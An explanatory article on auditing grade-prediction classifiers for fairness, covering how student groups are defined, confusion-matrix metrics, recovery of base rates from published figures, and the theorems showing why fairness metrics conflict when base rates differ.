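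Their method starts with the Twenty Statements Test, a survey from the 1950s that asks people to answer the question "Who am I?" in up to 20 ways. Researchers sort the answers into categories, some taken from earlier sociological work and others drawn from the answers. The categories form a hierarchy, so an analyst can combine athletic and technological activities under "Interests and Activities" or keep them separate. The auditor then calculates the usual fairness metrics for the resulting groups.

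Belitz, Lee and colleagues tried the survey on 118 middle and high school students who used MATHia, an adaptive maths program (*Exploring Student Identity in Adaptive Learning Systems through Qualitative Data*). The students' answers mostly agreed with the school's records where both recorded the same information, but they were often more specific. Some students wrote that they were Portuguese, Filipino or from a particular African country. Five had ethnic identities that didn't fit neatly into American racial categories, and one non-binary student disagreed with the gender on file.

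More students mentioned being a student or being good at a subject, which the researchers call a learning identity, than mentioned gender or race. Students who mentioned a learning identity tended to complete more lessons, with a modest correlation of 0.227. Mentioning gender or race had no significant correlation with lessons completed. This test compared students who mentioned race with students who didn't, rather than Black students with White students, so it can't show that race is irrelevant to how well the program works.

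The best evidence for the approach so far comes from *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity* (Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues, 2025), which audited four models that detect emotions such as boredom and confusion in an adaptive maths system. The confusion detector performed worse for West African students. An audit based on school records like those in the district that Belitz and colleagues studied could not have found this, because those records use a single category, "African-American". Three of the four detectors also performed unevenly across groups defined by learner identity.

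Coding free text into these categories takes much longer than downloading the registrar's file. A college also can't easily compare its results with those of another college whose students produced different categories. Students also don't mention everything about themselves. Only 45 of the 118 students gave a race or ethnicity, and 43 of the 70 whom the school listed as African-American gave neither. An auditor who relied on the survey alone would leave most of those 70 students out of any comparison by race. The college also has to survey students while they are still enrolled, but a test set often consists of people who have already left.

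So self-descriptions probably work best as an addition to the registrar's categories. A college that can't afford the survey may still have useful unprotected attributes on file. *Predicting Early Dropout* (2021) compared groups by nationality, gender, type and location of high school, and admission grade. One error measure showed larger disparities between admission-grade groups, to the disadvantage of students with lower grades. This result needs careful interpretation because admission grades usually help to predict later success, so a model that uses them will tend to predict worse outcomes for students with low grades, even those who go on to do well.

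### Choosing the reference group

To measure a gap, the auditor has to choose what to compare each group with. In the merging example, the true positive rate for Black students is 60%, but the size of the gap depends on that choice.

| Black students compared with | Rate for comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| White students, the largest group | 78% | 18 points |
| All students | 80% | 20 points |
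| All students who are not Black | 81.4% | 21 points |
| Multicultural students, the group with the highest rate | 90% | 30 points |

Comparing each group with the best-served group gives the largest gaps, but the best-served group is often small, so its rate may be due to chance. It can also differ between metrics. A comparison with all students includes the group being examined on both sides, so the gap shrinks as that group gets larger. For most audits, gaps are easiest to interpret against a large, fixed reference group, as long as the report gives every group's rate so that readers can make other comparisons.

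However, the largest group isn't always the advantaged one. At the Ontario college, domestic students outnumbered international students by 97,599 to 70,951, yet the unadjusted classifier predicted success for 85.6% of international students and 70.4% of domestic ones. The auditor should explain the choice of reference group and not assume that the smaller group is worse off.

### Rules for choosing, merging and reporting groups

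1. Write down a reason for every attribute and category before calculating any metric. "The registrar uses these codes" will do if it's true.
2. Ask the registrar for the original codes, including the different codes for refused and missing answers, and keep them even if the published tables merge them.
3. Merge groups whose members share relevant circumstances. The Manila researchers reduced 18 locations to five by following the country's main island groups. By contrast, Lee and Kizilcec put any feature value with fewer than 30 instances into "Other" when they prepared their data. That may be harmless in a model's inputs, but as an audit group "Other" would contain students with nothing in common except being few.
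4. Before merging, try adding another term's students, provided that the same classifier scored them.
5. Count students as well as rows. The Manila data had 211,945 grades from 5,986 students, or about 35 each. The 49 students abroad would therefore supply roughly 1,700 rows if they were typical, which looks like plenty of data but is still 49 people.
6. Choose a short list of crossed groups in advance, and label any others as exploratory.
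7. For each group, publish how many students earned above-average grades and how many didn't. If the numbers are small enough to identify someone, write "fewer than 10" and list the group as not assessed.
8. Give students with missing data their own row in every table.

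## Calculating the group metrics from one classifier's results

After defining the groups, the auditor fills in a confusion matrix for each one, calculates ratios from its cells, and compares the ratios across groups. Common fairness metrics use different ratios, so two auditors with the same matrices can disagree about which group the classifier treats worse.

### Five metrics and the questions they answer

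Each matrix holds four counts: true positives (TP), false negatives (FN), false positives (FP) and true negatives (TN). They add up to n, the number of students in the group. A classifier satisfies a metric in this table if the formula gives the same result for every group.

| Metric | Formula for each group | Question about students |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) / n | Are students in each group equally likely to get a prediction of "above average"? |
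| Equality of opportunity | TP / (TP + FN) | Among students who earn above-average grades, does the classifier predict this equally often in each group? |
| Equalized odds | TP / (TP + FN) and FP / (FP + TN) | Is that so, and does the classifier also miss students who end below average equally often in each group? |
| Predictive parity | TP / (TP + FP) | When the classifier predicts "above average", is it right equally often in each group? |
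| Equal accuracy | (TP + TN) / n | Is the classifier right equally often in each group, counting both kinds of prediction? |

Research papers usually write these conditions as probabilities. Demographic parity between groups a and b is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b), where Ŷ is the prediction (1 means above average), A is the student's group, and the vertical bar means "among students with". Equality of opportunity compares only students whose label Y is 1, so the condition is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b). Predictive parity swaps the label and the prediction, which gives P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b).

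The names of these metrics vary more than their formulas, so it's safer to identify a metric by its formula. Many papers call demographic parity "statistical parity". *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses "error rate balance" for equalized odds, and Le Quy and colleagues use "predictive equality" for equal false positive rates alone.

Le Quy and colleagues illustrate the metrics with 100 invented students, 46 female and 54 male, and a classifier that predicts pass or fail.

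| | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 32 | 38 |
| False negatives | 4 | 6 |
| False positives | 4 | 5 |
| True negatives | 6 | 5 |
| Positive prediction rate | 36/46 = 78.3% | 43/54 = 79.6% |
| True positive rate | 32/36 = 88.9% | 38/44 = 86.4% |
| False positive rate | 4/10 = 40.0% | 5/10 = 50.0% |
| Precision | 32/36 = 88.9% | 38/43 = 88.4% |
| Accuracy | 38/46 = 82.6% | 43/54 = 79.6% |

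The paper gives the demographic parity gap in this example as 3.2 percentage points, but the formula gives about 1.4. The paper's calculation uses the 44 male students who actually passed instead of the 43 whom the classifier predicted to pass, so the 3.2 points are the gap in base rates. Both counts are 36 for female students, which makes the error easy to miss. Readers can catch it only because the paper includes all eight counts.

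### Weak points of each metric

Demographic parity doesn't use the label. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to it. A classifier can satisfy it by picking qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each group. And if base rates differ between groups, even a classifier that predicts every outcome correctly will fail it. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, Kizilcec and Lee (2020), who also produced the worked example, still see some value in it because many institutions hope to reach equal rates across groups in the long run.

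Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds and equality of opportunity as replacements. A perfect classifier always satisfies both. In their lending example, equality of opportunity means that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one in every group. It puts no condition on people who would default. A grade-prediction classifier can therefore satisfy equality of opportunity while missing struggling students in one group far more often than in another.

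An obviously unfair classifier can satisfy predictive parity. Kizilcec and Lee imagine predicting dropout, with "will drop out" as the positive prediction, when 25% of men and 50% of women drop out. If there are 100 of each, a system that flags all the men has a precision of 25%. If it also flags four women, one of whom drops out, its precision for women is 25% too. But the system offers help to every man and misses 49 of the 50 women who drop out.

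Equal accuracy is the easiest metric to explain to a committee but probably the least informative, because it counts false positives and false negatives together.

### The published results of the worked example

Lee and Kizilcec report four metrics for each group at the classifier's threshold of 0.5. Each gap below is the second group's value minus the first's.

| | URM | Non-URM | Gap | Men | Women | Gap |
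|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.695 | 0.735 | 0.040 | 0.694 | 0.755 | 0.061 |
| True positive rate | 0.649 | 0.851 | 0.202 | 0.755 | 0.860 | 0.105 |
| Positive prediction rate | 0.473 | 0.754 | 0.281 | 0.624 | 0.753 | 0.129 |
| Precision | 0.770 | 0.787 | 0.017 | 0.753 | 0.805 | 0.052 |

Among students who earned an above-average grade, the classifier correctly predicted it for 64.9% of URM students and 85.1% of non-URM students. It made a positive prediction for fewer than half of all URM students, compared with three-quarters of non-URM students. Positive predictions were about equally reliable for both groups, correct 77.0% of the time for URM students and 78.7% for non-URM students. Lee and Kizilcec conclude that the classifier is unfair to URM students and to men on demographic parity and equality of opportunity, but fair on predictive parity.

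An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have found a four-point gap between the racial groups and might well have stopped there.

### Differences and ratios

An auditor can express any of these gaps as a difference or as a ratio. The URM true positive rate is 20.2 percentage points below the non-URM rate, or 0.76 times that rate. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) uses both forms to compare positive prediction rates. Its demographic parity metric is the difference between the two groups' rates, which must stay below a small tolerance, and its "disparate impact" metric is their ratio, which must be at least 0.8.

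The 0.8 comes from American employment law. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a hiring rate for one group that is less than 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule was never meant for grade predictions, and its future is uncertain. The EEOC, which enforces US employment discrimination law, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines containing the rule for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review notes that the withdrawal would not bind other agencies that use the guidelines.

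Some auditors apply the rule to classifiers anyway, but the worked example shows why they should be careful. The URM positive prediction rate is 0.63 times the non-URM rate, which fails the rule. For gender, whether the classifier passes depends on which prediction the auditor counts.

| | Men | Women | Difference | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions | 62.4% | 75.3% | 12.9 points | 0.83 (passes) |
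| Flags | 37.6% | 24.7% | 12.9 points | 0.66 (fails) |

Every student gets either a positive prediction or a flag, so both rows describe the same predictions. The difference between groups is the same size in both rows, but the ratio changes. Software can cause the same problem without the user noticing. *Fairmetrics* (2025), a package for the statistical language R, measures equality of opportunity by comparing false negative rates. In the worked example these are 35.1% for URM students and 14.9% for non-URM students, so the URM rate is about 2.4 times as high. The ratio of true positive rates is 0.76, which is also correct but makes the gap look much smaller.

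Ratios are more useful than differences when the outcome is rare. If an honours section admits 4% of one group and 2% of another, students in the second group have half the chance of admission, although the difference is only two points. A two-point difference between 80% and 82% hardly matters. In most grade-prediction audits, the rates are well away from zero, so differences are easier to interpret. If the report gives both groups' rates, readers can calculate either measure.

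The sign of a difference shows which group is worse off, but many formulas discard it by taking the absolute value. Le Quy and colleagues also reduce equalized odds to a single number from 0 to 2 by adding the absolute gaps in true positive and false positive rates. A result of 0.4 could mean a large gap in one rate or moderate gaps in both, possibly to the disadvantage of different groups.

### Recovering the base rates and false positive rates

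Lee and Kizilcec don't publish each group's base rate or false positive rate, but their other figures determine both:

base rate = positive prediction rate × precision ÷ true positive rate

false positive rate = positive prediction rate × (1 − precision) ÷ (1 − base rate)

For URM students, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The classifier gave 47.3% of the group a positive prediction, and 77.0% of those predictions were right. So 0.473 × 0.770 = 0.364, or 36.4% of the group, are true positives.
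2. Those true positives are 64.9% of all the URM students who earned an above-average grade. The base rate is therefore 0.364 ÷ 0.649 = 0.561.
3. The other 23.0% of positive predictions were wrong, which makes 0.473 × 0.230 = 0.109, or 10.9% of the group, false positives.
4. If 56.1% of the group did well, 43.9% ended below average. The false positive rate is 0.109 ÷ 0.439 = 0.248.

The same steps give the figures for the other groups.

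| | URM | Non-URM | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives, as a share of the group | 0.364 | 0.593 | 0.470 | 0.606 |
| Base rate | 0.561 | 0.697 | 0.622 | 0.705 |
| False positives, as a share of the group | 0.109 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.147 |
| False positive rate | 0.248 | 0.531 | 0.408 | 0.497 |
| Accuracy rebuilt from the rows above | 0.694 | 0.736 | 0.693 | 0.754 |
| Accuracy as published | 0.695 | 0.735 | 0.694 | 0.755 |

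The last two rows check the results by comparing recalculated accuracy with published accuracy. Accuracy is the share of true positives plus the share of true negatives, and the share of true negatives is the share of students who ended below average minus the share of false positives. For URM students, accuracy is 0.364 + (0.439 − 0.109) = 0.694. The earlier steps did not use published accuracy, so a misprint in one of the other figures would probably make the two rows disagree. They match to within 0.001 for all four groups. Rounding in the published figures could shift the recovered false positive rates by at most about a quarter of a percentage point.

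Chouldechova gives a formula that combines these steps: false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate, where p is the base rate. It gives the same 0.248 for URM students because it rearranges the same algebra. The formula also shows why the metrics conflict when base rates differ, which the next section covers.

In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) tried to reconstruct the confusion matrices behind 2,456 results from 49 papers on predicting software defects. About 11% of the results were inconsistent, for example because a recalculated metric differed from the printed one by more than rounding could explain. Another 29% came with too little information to check. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) extends the method to 20 common scores.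 An inconsistency proves that either a reported score or the reader's assumption about the experiment is wrong, but scores can be consistent and still be wrong.

The base rates also give a rough estimate of the group sizes. Across the whole test set, 66.6% of students earned an above-average grade. If every row falls into one of the two groups, rates of 56.1% for URM students and 69.7% for the others produce that average only if about 23% of the students are URM, which is about 270 of the roughly 1,180 rows. With those proportions, the two groups' accuracies average 0.726, in line with the overall 0.73 that Lee and Kizilcec report. The URM false positive rate of 25% therefore comes from about 30 of the roughly 120 URM students who did not earn an above-average grade. That is enough for a rough estimate, but the exact rate could easily be several points off.

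### How much of the gap a perfect classifier would show

Given the recovered base rates, a classifier that predicted every grade correctly would give positive predictions to 56.1% of URM students and 69.7% of non-URM students, a demographic parity gap of 13.6 points. This classifier's actual gap is 28.1 points, about twice as large.

The extra 14.5 points come from errors in opposite directions. The classifier was too pessimistic about URM students, giving positive predictions to 47.3% of them when 56.1% did well. It was too optimistic about non-URM students, with 75.4% against 69.7%. Lee and Kizilcec's table alone shows only that one group received many more positive predictions, which could simply have reflected a difference in grades. An audit that reports a demographic parity gap should always put the base rate gap beside it. (If instructors graded one group more harshly, of course, the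 base rate gap would itself be partly a product of bias.)

### Which group is worse off

Both errors are easier to see as numbers of students than as shares. The results for every 1,000 students in each group are as follows.

| | URM | Non-URM |
|---|---|---|
| Did well, predicted to do well | 364 | 593 |
| Did well, but flagged | 197 | 104 |
| Ended below average, but not flagged | 109 | 161 |
| Ended below average, and flagged | 330 | 142 |

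If flagged students lose an opportunity, the students harmed are those in the second row. They make up 35% of successful URM students (197 of 561) and 15% of successful non-URM students (104 of 697), so URM students are clearly worse off.

If a flag brings support, the students harmed are those in the third row, who ended below average but were not flagged. They are 109 of the 439 URM students who ended below average (25%) and 161 of the 303 non-URM students who did (53%), so in this use the classifier is unfair to non-URM students. Lee and Kizilcec conclude that it is unfair to URM students, which is true only for the first use, even though they introduce the classifier mainly as a way to find students who need support.

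The demographic parity result reverses too. Flags go to 52.7% of URM students and 24.6% of non-URM students. If flags bring help, the URM group gets more than twice as much of it per student. Some of those calls go to students who don't need them, but the proportion is similar in both groups. Of the flagged students, 63% of URM students and 58% of non-URM students did end below average. (*Fairmetrics* calls equality on this measure negative predictive parity, and for a college that runs a support programme it is more relevant than the ordinary kind.)

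Most real uses probably lie between these two, because a flag that brings help can also lower an instructor's expectations. We can use the table to work out how harmful a needless flag must be to change the verdict. Let h be the harm of a needless flag as a fraction of the harm of missing a struggling student. Total harm per 1,000 students is then 109 + 197h for the URM group and 161 + 104h for the non-URM group. The two are equal when h is about 0.56. Above that value, URM students are worse off on average, and below it non-URM students are. Few colleges could confidently state their own value of h. But someone who believes that needless flags are nearly harmless, as Anderson and colleagues argued about their own advising models, should not describe this classifier as biased against URM students.

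The same ambiguity arises in criminal justice. Chouldechova's analysis of risk scores for defendants covers cases where a high score brings a harsher penalty. She notes that other scores are meant to direct efforts to reduce a person's risk, so a high score can be a benefit.

The choice of positive class can change which group appears to be harmed. Hardt and colleagues describe the positive outcome as typically the "advantaged" one, such as repaying a loan. A developer who builds an early-warning system may instead make "at risk" the positive class, and equality of opportunity then compares how often the system finds struggling students in each group. In the worked example, it finds 75% of struggling URM students and 47% of struggling non-URM students. Two auditors using different positive classes could therefore both report a failure of equality of opportunity, with gaps of 20 and 28 points,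 but name different groups as the victims. Predictive parity also changes meaning when the classes are swapped. Demographic parity, equalized odds and equal accuracy compare the same information either way, as long as the auditor uses differences rather than ratios.

### The same calculation for gender

The gender gaps are smaller but follow the same pattern. The classifier flagged 24.5% of the men and 14.0% of the women who went on to earn above-average grades. It missed 41% of the men and 50% of the women who ended below average. Men are at a disadvantage if a flag closes off an opportunity, but if it brings support, struggling women are more likely to miss out.

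Unlike the racial comparison, the gender comparison gives different answers for rates and counts. A struggling woman is more likely to be missed than a struggling man, but the classifier misses slightly more struggling men than women per 1,000 students (154 against 147) because more men end below average (378 against 295). *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns against using the false positive rate as a proxy for how well off a whole group is. The rate can fall just because its denominator grows, without any change for the people the classifier gets wrong. An auditor should compare rates to check whether the system treats similar students alike, but a dean needs the counts to know how many students of each gender go without help.

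In the Ontario college data, too, women had both the higher true positive rate and the higher false positive rate. Among students who did not finish on time, McConvey and colleagues' unadjusted classifier wrongly predicted that 47.6% of women and 32.1% of men would. The gap by age was larger, with the same error made for 61.9% of those over 35 and 33.9% of those under 25. This is probably because a group whose past students did well gets higher scores overall, so more of its members clear the threshold, including those who will struggle. An audit limited to true positive rates would find that this college's classifier served women and older students best.

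### Counts to publish

Lee and Kizilcec's figures can be recovered only because they happened to publish the right four rates to three decimal places. If they had published only accuracy and true positive rates, readers could not have worked out how often the classifier missed struggling students. Over a quarter of the results that Shepperd and colleagues examined had the same kind of gap. An audit report can avoid this problem by publishing counts.

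1. Publish all four cells of the confusion matrix for each group, as whole numbers. Two groups need only eight numbers, and every metric in this section follows from them.
2. State in words which prediction counts as positive and what threshold produced the counts. "Positive means predicted at or above the course median, at a score of 0.5 or higher" is enough.
3. Give the total number of students in the test set, and check that the groups add up to it. If they don't, the difference should equal the number of students with no recorded group.
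4. Count the students left out of the matrices, by group and by reason, such as withdrawal or a missing grade.
5. Add, for each group, the number of flagged students whom staff can reach and the number of distinct students.
6. If the label uses each course's own median, publish the cells for each course too, at least in a spreadsheet. Two courses with very different base rates can produce a gap in the total that neither course has.
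7. Check what readers could work out from the figures before hiding any small cell. Anyone can recover a single missing cell by subtracting the others from the total, and rates published to three decimals can reveal small counts just as they revealed the missing rates here. Usually a second cell has to be hidden as well, or the group left out of the public table.

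## Why the metrics conflict and how to choose among them

The classifier in the worked example meets predictive parity between URM and non-URM students almost exactly, but misses equality of opportunity by 20 percentage points and demographic parity by 28. A better model could narrow those gaps, but no useful classifier can satisfy all three metrics at once when the groups have different base rates, so the auditor has to decide which metric matters most.

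### One identity

The formula that gave the worked example's base rates is a rearrangement of a simple identity, in which each side is the share of a group who are true positives:

positive prediction rate × precision = true positive rate × base rate

Demographic parity, predictive parity and equality of opportunity each require one of the first three rates to be equal across groups. If all three hold, the base rates must also be equal, unless the true positive rate is zero, meaning the classifier never identifies a successful student.

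In *Evaluation of Fairness Trade-offs in Predicting Student Success*, Lee and Kizilcec go further and say that no two of these three metrics can hold at once. That is too strong, because any two can hold if the third differs between groups enough to offset the difference in base rates. Here are all three pairings for groups with base rates of 56% and 70%, close to those of URM and non-URM students.

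| Metrics that hold | Base rate | True positive rate | Positive prediction rate | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of opportunity and predictive parity | 56% | 80% | 56% | 80% | 25% |
| | 70% | 80% | 70% | 80% | 47% |
| Equality of opportunity and demographic parity | 56% | 80% | 60% | 75% | 35% |
| | 70% | 80% | 60% | 93% | 13% |
| Demographic parity and predictive parity | 56% | 86% | 60% | 80% | 27% |
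| | 70% | 69% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The false positive rate differs in every pairing. A college running a support programme might be pleased with equal true positive rates and equal precision, but it would miss 47% of the struggling students in one group and 25% in the other.

Lee and Kizilcec's claim is true of stricter versions of the metrics. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, proves that any two of demographic parity, equalized odds and a stricter form of predictive parity (which also requires flags to be equally reliable) conflict when base rates differ, apart from a few degenerate cases. Equality of opportunity can coexist with demographic parity because it is only half of equalized odds. Equalized odds can't, because a group's positive prediction rate equals its false positive rate plus its base rate times the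 difference between its true and false positive rates. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates but different base rates, their positive prediction rates can match only if the true and false positive rates are equal to each other. Successful and struggling students would then be equally likely to get a positive prediction, so the predictions would be useless.

A real classifier may not be able to reach the combinations in the table. At a threshold of 0.46, the worked example's model gives a positive prediction to 76.1% of successful URM students, and its false positive rate for URM students is about 30%. Raising the true positive rate from 76.1% to 80% requires a lower threshold, which can't reduce the false positive rate. So no single threshold gives URM students a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 25%. Reaching both would take a more accurate model.

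### The two theorems

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct for the data, in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended. Chouldechova proved that this kind of disagreement is unavoidable when base rates differ.

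Chouldechova's theorem shows that if a classifier at a fixed threshold has the same precision in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rate and true positive rate can't both be the same. Precision, the true positive rate and the base rate together determine the false positive rate, so if the groups differ only in base rate, their false positive rates must differ too.

The theorem doesn't apply if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. It also doesn't apply to any classifier with no false positives. For example, a very cautious classifier might give positive predictions to a fifth of the successful students in each group and to nobody else. Precision is then 100% in both groups and the error rates match, but its flags (negative predictions) are not equally reliable. About 50% of flagged students end below average in a group with a base rate of 56%, compared with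 about 35% in a group with a base rate of 70%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, a score of 0.7 means that 70% of such students succeed, and likewise for every other score.
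- **Balance for the positive class:** students who succeed have the same average score in each group.
- **Balance for the negative class:** students who don't succeed have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the features allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. The proof needs only school algebra. Let successful students average a score of m in both groups, and let the others average k. A group with base rate b then has an average score of b × m + (1 − b) × k. Calibration requires this average to equal b, so

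b = b × m + (1 − b) × k, which rearranges to b × (1 − m + k) = k.

Two different values of b can satisfy that equation only if k is 0 and m is 1, which means every successful student scores 1 and every other student scores 0.

When base rates are equal across groups, a developer can easily meet all three conditions by giving every student the same score, equal to the base rate, but these scores would not help an advisor distinguish between students.

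The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the software with an advisor who estimates each student's chances from experience doesn't remove the conflict.

### How large the gaps have to be

The theorems rule out exact equality, which no auditor would expect to find anyway. Dividing one group's identity by the other's gives a better idea of how far the metrics must be from parity. The ratio of positive prediction rates times the ratio of precisions must equal the ratio of true positive rates times the ratio of base rates. For base rates of 56% and 70%, the ratio of base rates is 0.80. If two metrics are exactly equal across groups, the third must differ by that full ratio, as when precision is 75% in one group and 93% in the other. If the difference is spread evenly across all three, each is only about 7 or 8% away from parity.

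Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) show in *The Possibility of Fairness* that if practitioners accept small gaps, many models can satisfy constraints that look incompatible. For example, with a separate threshold for each group, Lee and Kizilcec's classifier had gaps between URM and non-URM students of 0.1 points in true positive rate, 8.0 in positive prediction rate and 6.8 in precision.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal if the three conditions nearly hold. This and the previous result can both be true, because "nearly" can allow large differences when groups differ by 14 points and the college tolerates gaps of 8. The conflict grows as base rates move apart. At base rates of 30% and 70%, the ratio between them is 0.43, and sharing that disparity evenly would still leave each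 metric about 25 to 33% away from parity.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that violations of Kleinberg and colleagues' three conditions combine into a single total, which depends on how a model's errors line up with the groups' differences in outcomes. For models that are calibrated overall, accuracy and fairness therefore improve together. A college facing a difficult trade-off might do better to look for a more informative feature, such as an early quiz, than to argue about which metric to sacrifice.

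### Why ordinary training favours calibration

Training a classifier tends to favour one of these metrics even when its developers never think about fairness. A training algorithm adjusts scores to reduce a penalty, often the squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for an above-average grade, 0 otherwise). Suppose a model gives a score of 0.5 to 100 women with similar records, and 70 of them earn above-average grades. The total penalty is 100 × 0.25 = 25. If the model scores them 0.7 instead, the penalty falls to 70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49 = 21. Training therefore pushes scores towards the true success rate of any group the model can recognise, but the penalty does not reward equal error rates across groups.

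*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) proves that a model's calibration gap is limited by its excess loss, which is how much worse the model does than the best possible score that uses both the features and the student's group. With squared-error loss, the average calibration gap is at most four times the square root of the excess loss. The bound for a single group gets looser as the group's share of the population shrinks.

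They also proved that a model with low excess loss must generally violate balance between groups, by at least an amount that depends on how far apart the base rates are and how much of the outcome even the best score can't predict. In their experiment on census records of 48,842 people, the calibration gap shrank as they added training data, but the gap in average scores among people with the same outcome did not. A college therefore probably can't fix unequal error rates just by collecting more years of records.

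The result depends on a flexible enough model, enough data, and features that reveal group membership at least approximately. Calibration is also not a high standard, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a model that gives everyone their group's average is calibrated. In the worked example, that model would score every URM student 0.56 and every non-URM student 0.70. With a threshold of 0.6, it would flag every URM student and nobody else.

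Lee and Kizilcec cite this theorem to explain why their classifier satisfied predictive parity without adjustment. The explanation is plausible, but equal precision at one threshold doesn't show that scores are calibrated, and their figures suggest that these weren't. Lowering the URM threshold from 0.50 to 0.46 gave positive predictions to another 8.3% of URM students, about 75% of whom did well. Raising the non-URM threshold from 0.50 to 0.59 removed positive predictions from 11.8% of non-URM students, about 53% of whom did well. Among the students affected by these changes, the URM students had lower scores but did better. With only about 22 URM students in this comparison, the result is a reason to check calibration but doesn't prove that the scores are miscalibrated.

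### The case against equal error rates

Some researchers think unequal error rates often don't indicate unfairness. In this invented example, every student's score is exactly right, and the college flags students who score below 0.5.

| Score | Group A students | Of these, end below average | Group B students | Of these, end below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (flagged) | 40 | 32 | 20 | 16 |
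| 0.6 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 53 | 100 | 39 |

The classifier misses 21 of group A's 53 struggling students (40%) and 23 of group B's 39 (59%). Yet students with the same score have the same chance of success and get the same treatment, whatever their group. To bring group B's miss rate down to 40%, the college would have to flag about 19 of the 50 group B students who score 0.6, while flagging none of the 50 group A students with the same score.

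A decision rule is best judged by how it treats students near the threshold, but its error rates also depend on students far from it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls this the problem of infra-marginality. For example, if 40 more students with scores of 0.2 enrolled in group A, the group's false positive rate would fall from 40% to 25%.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) shows that a single threshold for everyone is the best rule if acting on a case always uses the same resources and brings the same benefit when the case needs it. Requiring demographic parity or equal false positive rates generally means setting different thresholds for different groups, which gives a worse total result. For example, if a college thinks a call is worth making whenever a student has more than a one-in-three chance of ending below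 average, advisors should call every student whose predicted chance of finishing average or above is less than 0.67. The argument assumes that the scores are accurate and that a call takes the same resources and helps equally for every student who needs it. Equal benefit seems doubtful to me in advising, where a first-generation student may gain much more from a call than a student whose parents are professors.

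*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) extends the objection to most performance metrics. It considers the best possible model under several assumptions about how groups differ, such as in their mix of features or in how features relate to the outcome. None of these assumptions guarantees that the best model performs equally well for every group, even with unlimited, representative data.

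An auditor can add a controlled comparison to the usual comparison of error rates across groups. The auditor picks a variable that might explain the gap, such as prior grades, and reweights the whole student body to match one group's mix of prior grades. If the reweighted students have the same error rate as the group, the mix of prior grades explains the gap. If the auditor reweights by score instead, this tests whether a given score means the same thing in the group as it does overall. In census data, differences in features explained more of the racial gaps in predicting income than in predicting public health insurance.

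Pfohl and colleagues warn that a badly fitted model can pass the comparison, because reweighting can't separate poor predictions from hard cases. They also warn that if the data selectively leave out some people, neither comparison is reliable without assumptions about who is missing. Grade records have this problem when they omit students who withdrew.

### Replies to the objection

*Classification* replies that error rates show which students the model's mistakes harm. In the example, struggling students in Group B go without help more often, however accurate the scores are. Measuring this difference also gives the college a reason to improve the model. Of the 50 students in each group who score 0.6, 30 will do well and 20 won't. A feature that told them apart would help both groups without separate thresholds.

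Raghavan's *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes how philosophers disagree about this too. Hedden argues that unequal error rates aren't unfair in themselves, because an optimal predictor can have them even when group membership doesn't influence it and base rates are equal. Hellman answers that calibration is about whether beliefs are accurate, whereas fairness is about actions, and prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, which shows how a decision-maker trades one error against the other. In the worked example, this ratio is about 0.55 for URM students and 1.55 for non-URM students.

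Raghavan also notes that unequal errors may be less troubling when a prediction brings help instead of punishment. That is true of a good support programme, but it may be little comfort to a student who is never offered help.

Error rates are worth measuring for each group, even though the infra-marginality objection is a good reason not to force them to be equal. If an auditor finds a large gap in error rates, the next step is to check whether students with the same score succeed equally often in each group. If they do, the remedy is probably better features or more advising capacity. If they don't, the scores favour one group. Neither comparing error rates nor comparing success rates at the same score can detect biased grading.

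### Why a small gap is not enough

A 2022 comparison by Le Quy and colleagues shows what can happen if a college simply picks the model with the smallest gaps. They tested six models on five educational datasets and calculated seven fairness measures for each. Three of the models gave the following results when predicting who would pass the bar exam, using records of 20,798 US law students.

| | AdaFair | Naive Bayes | Neural network |
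|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.2% | 81.9% | 90.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% |
| Gap in positive prediction rates | 0 | 52.5 points | 23.7 points |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0 | 46.7 points | 12.4 points |
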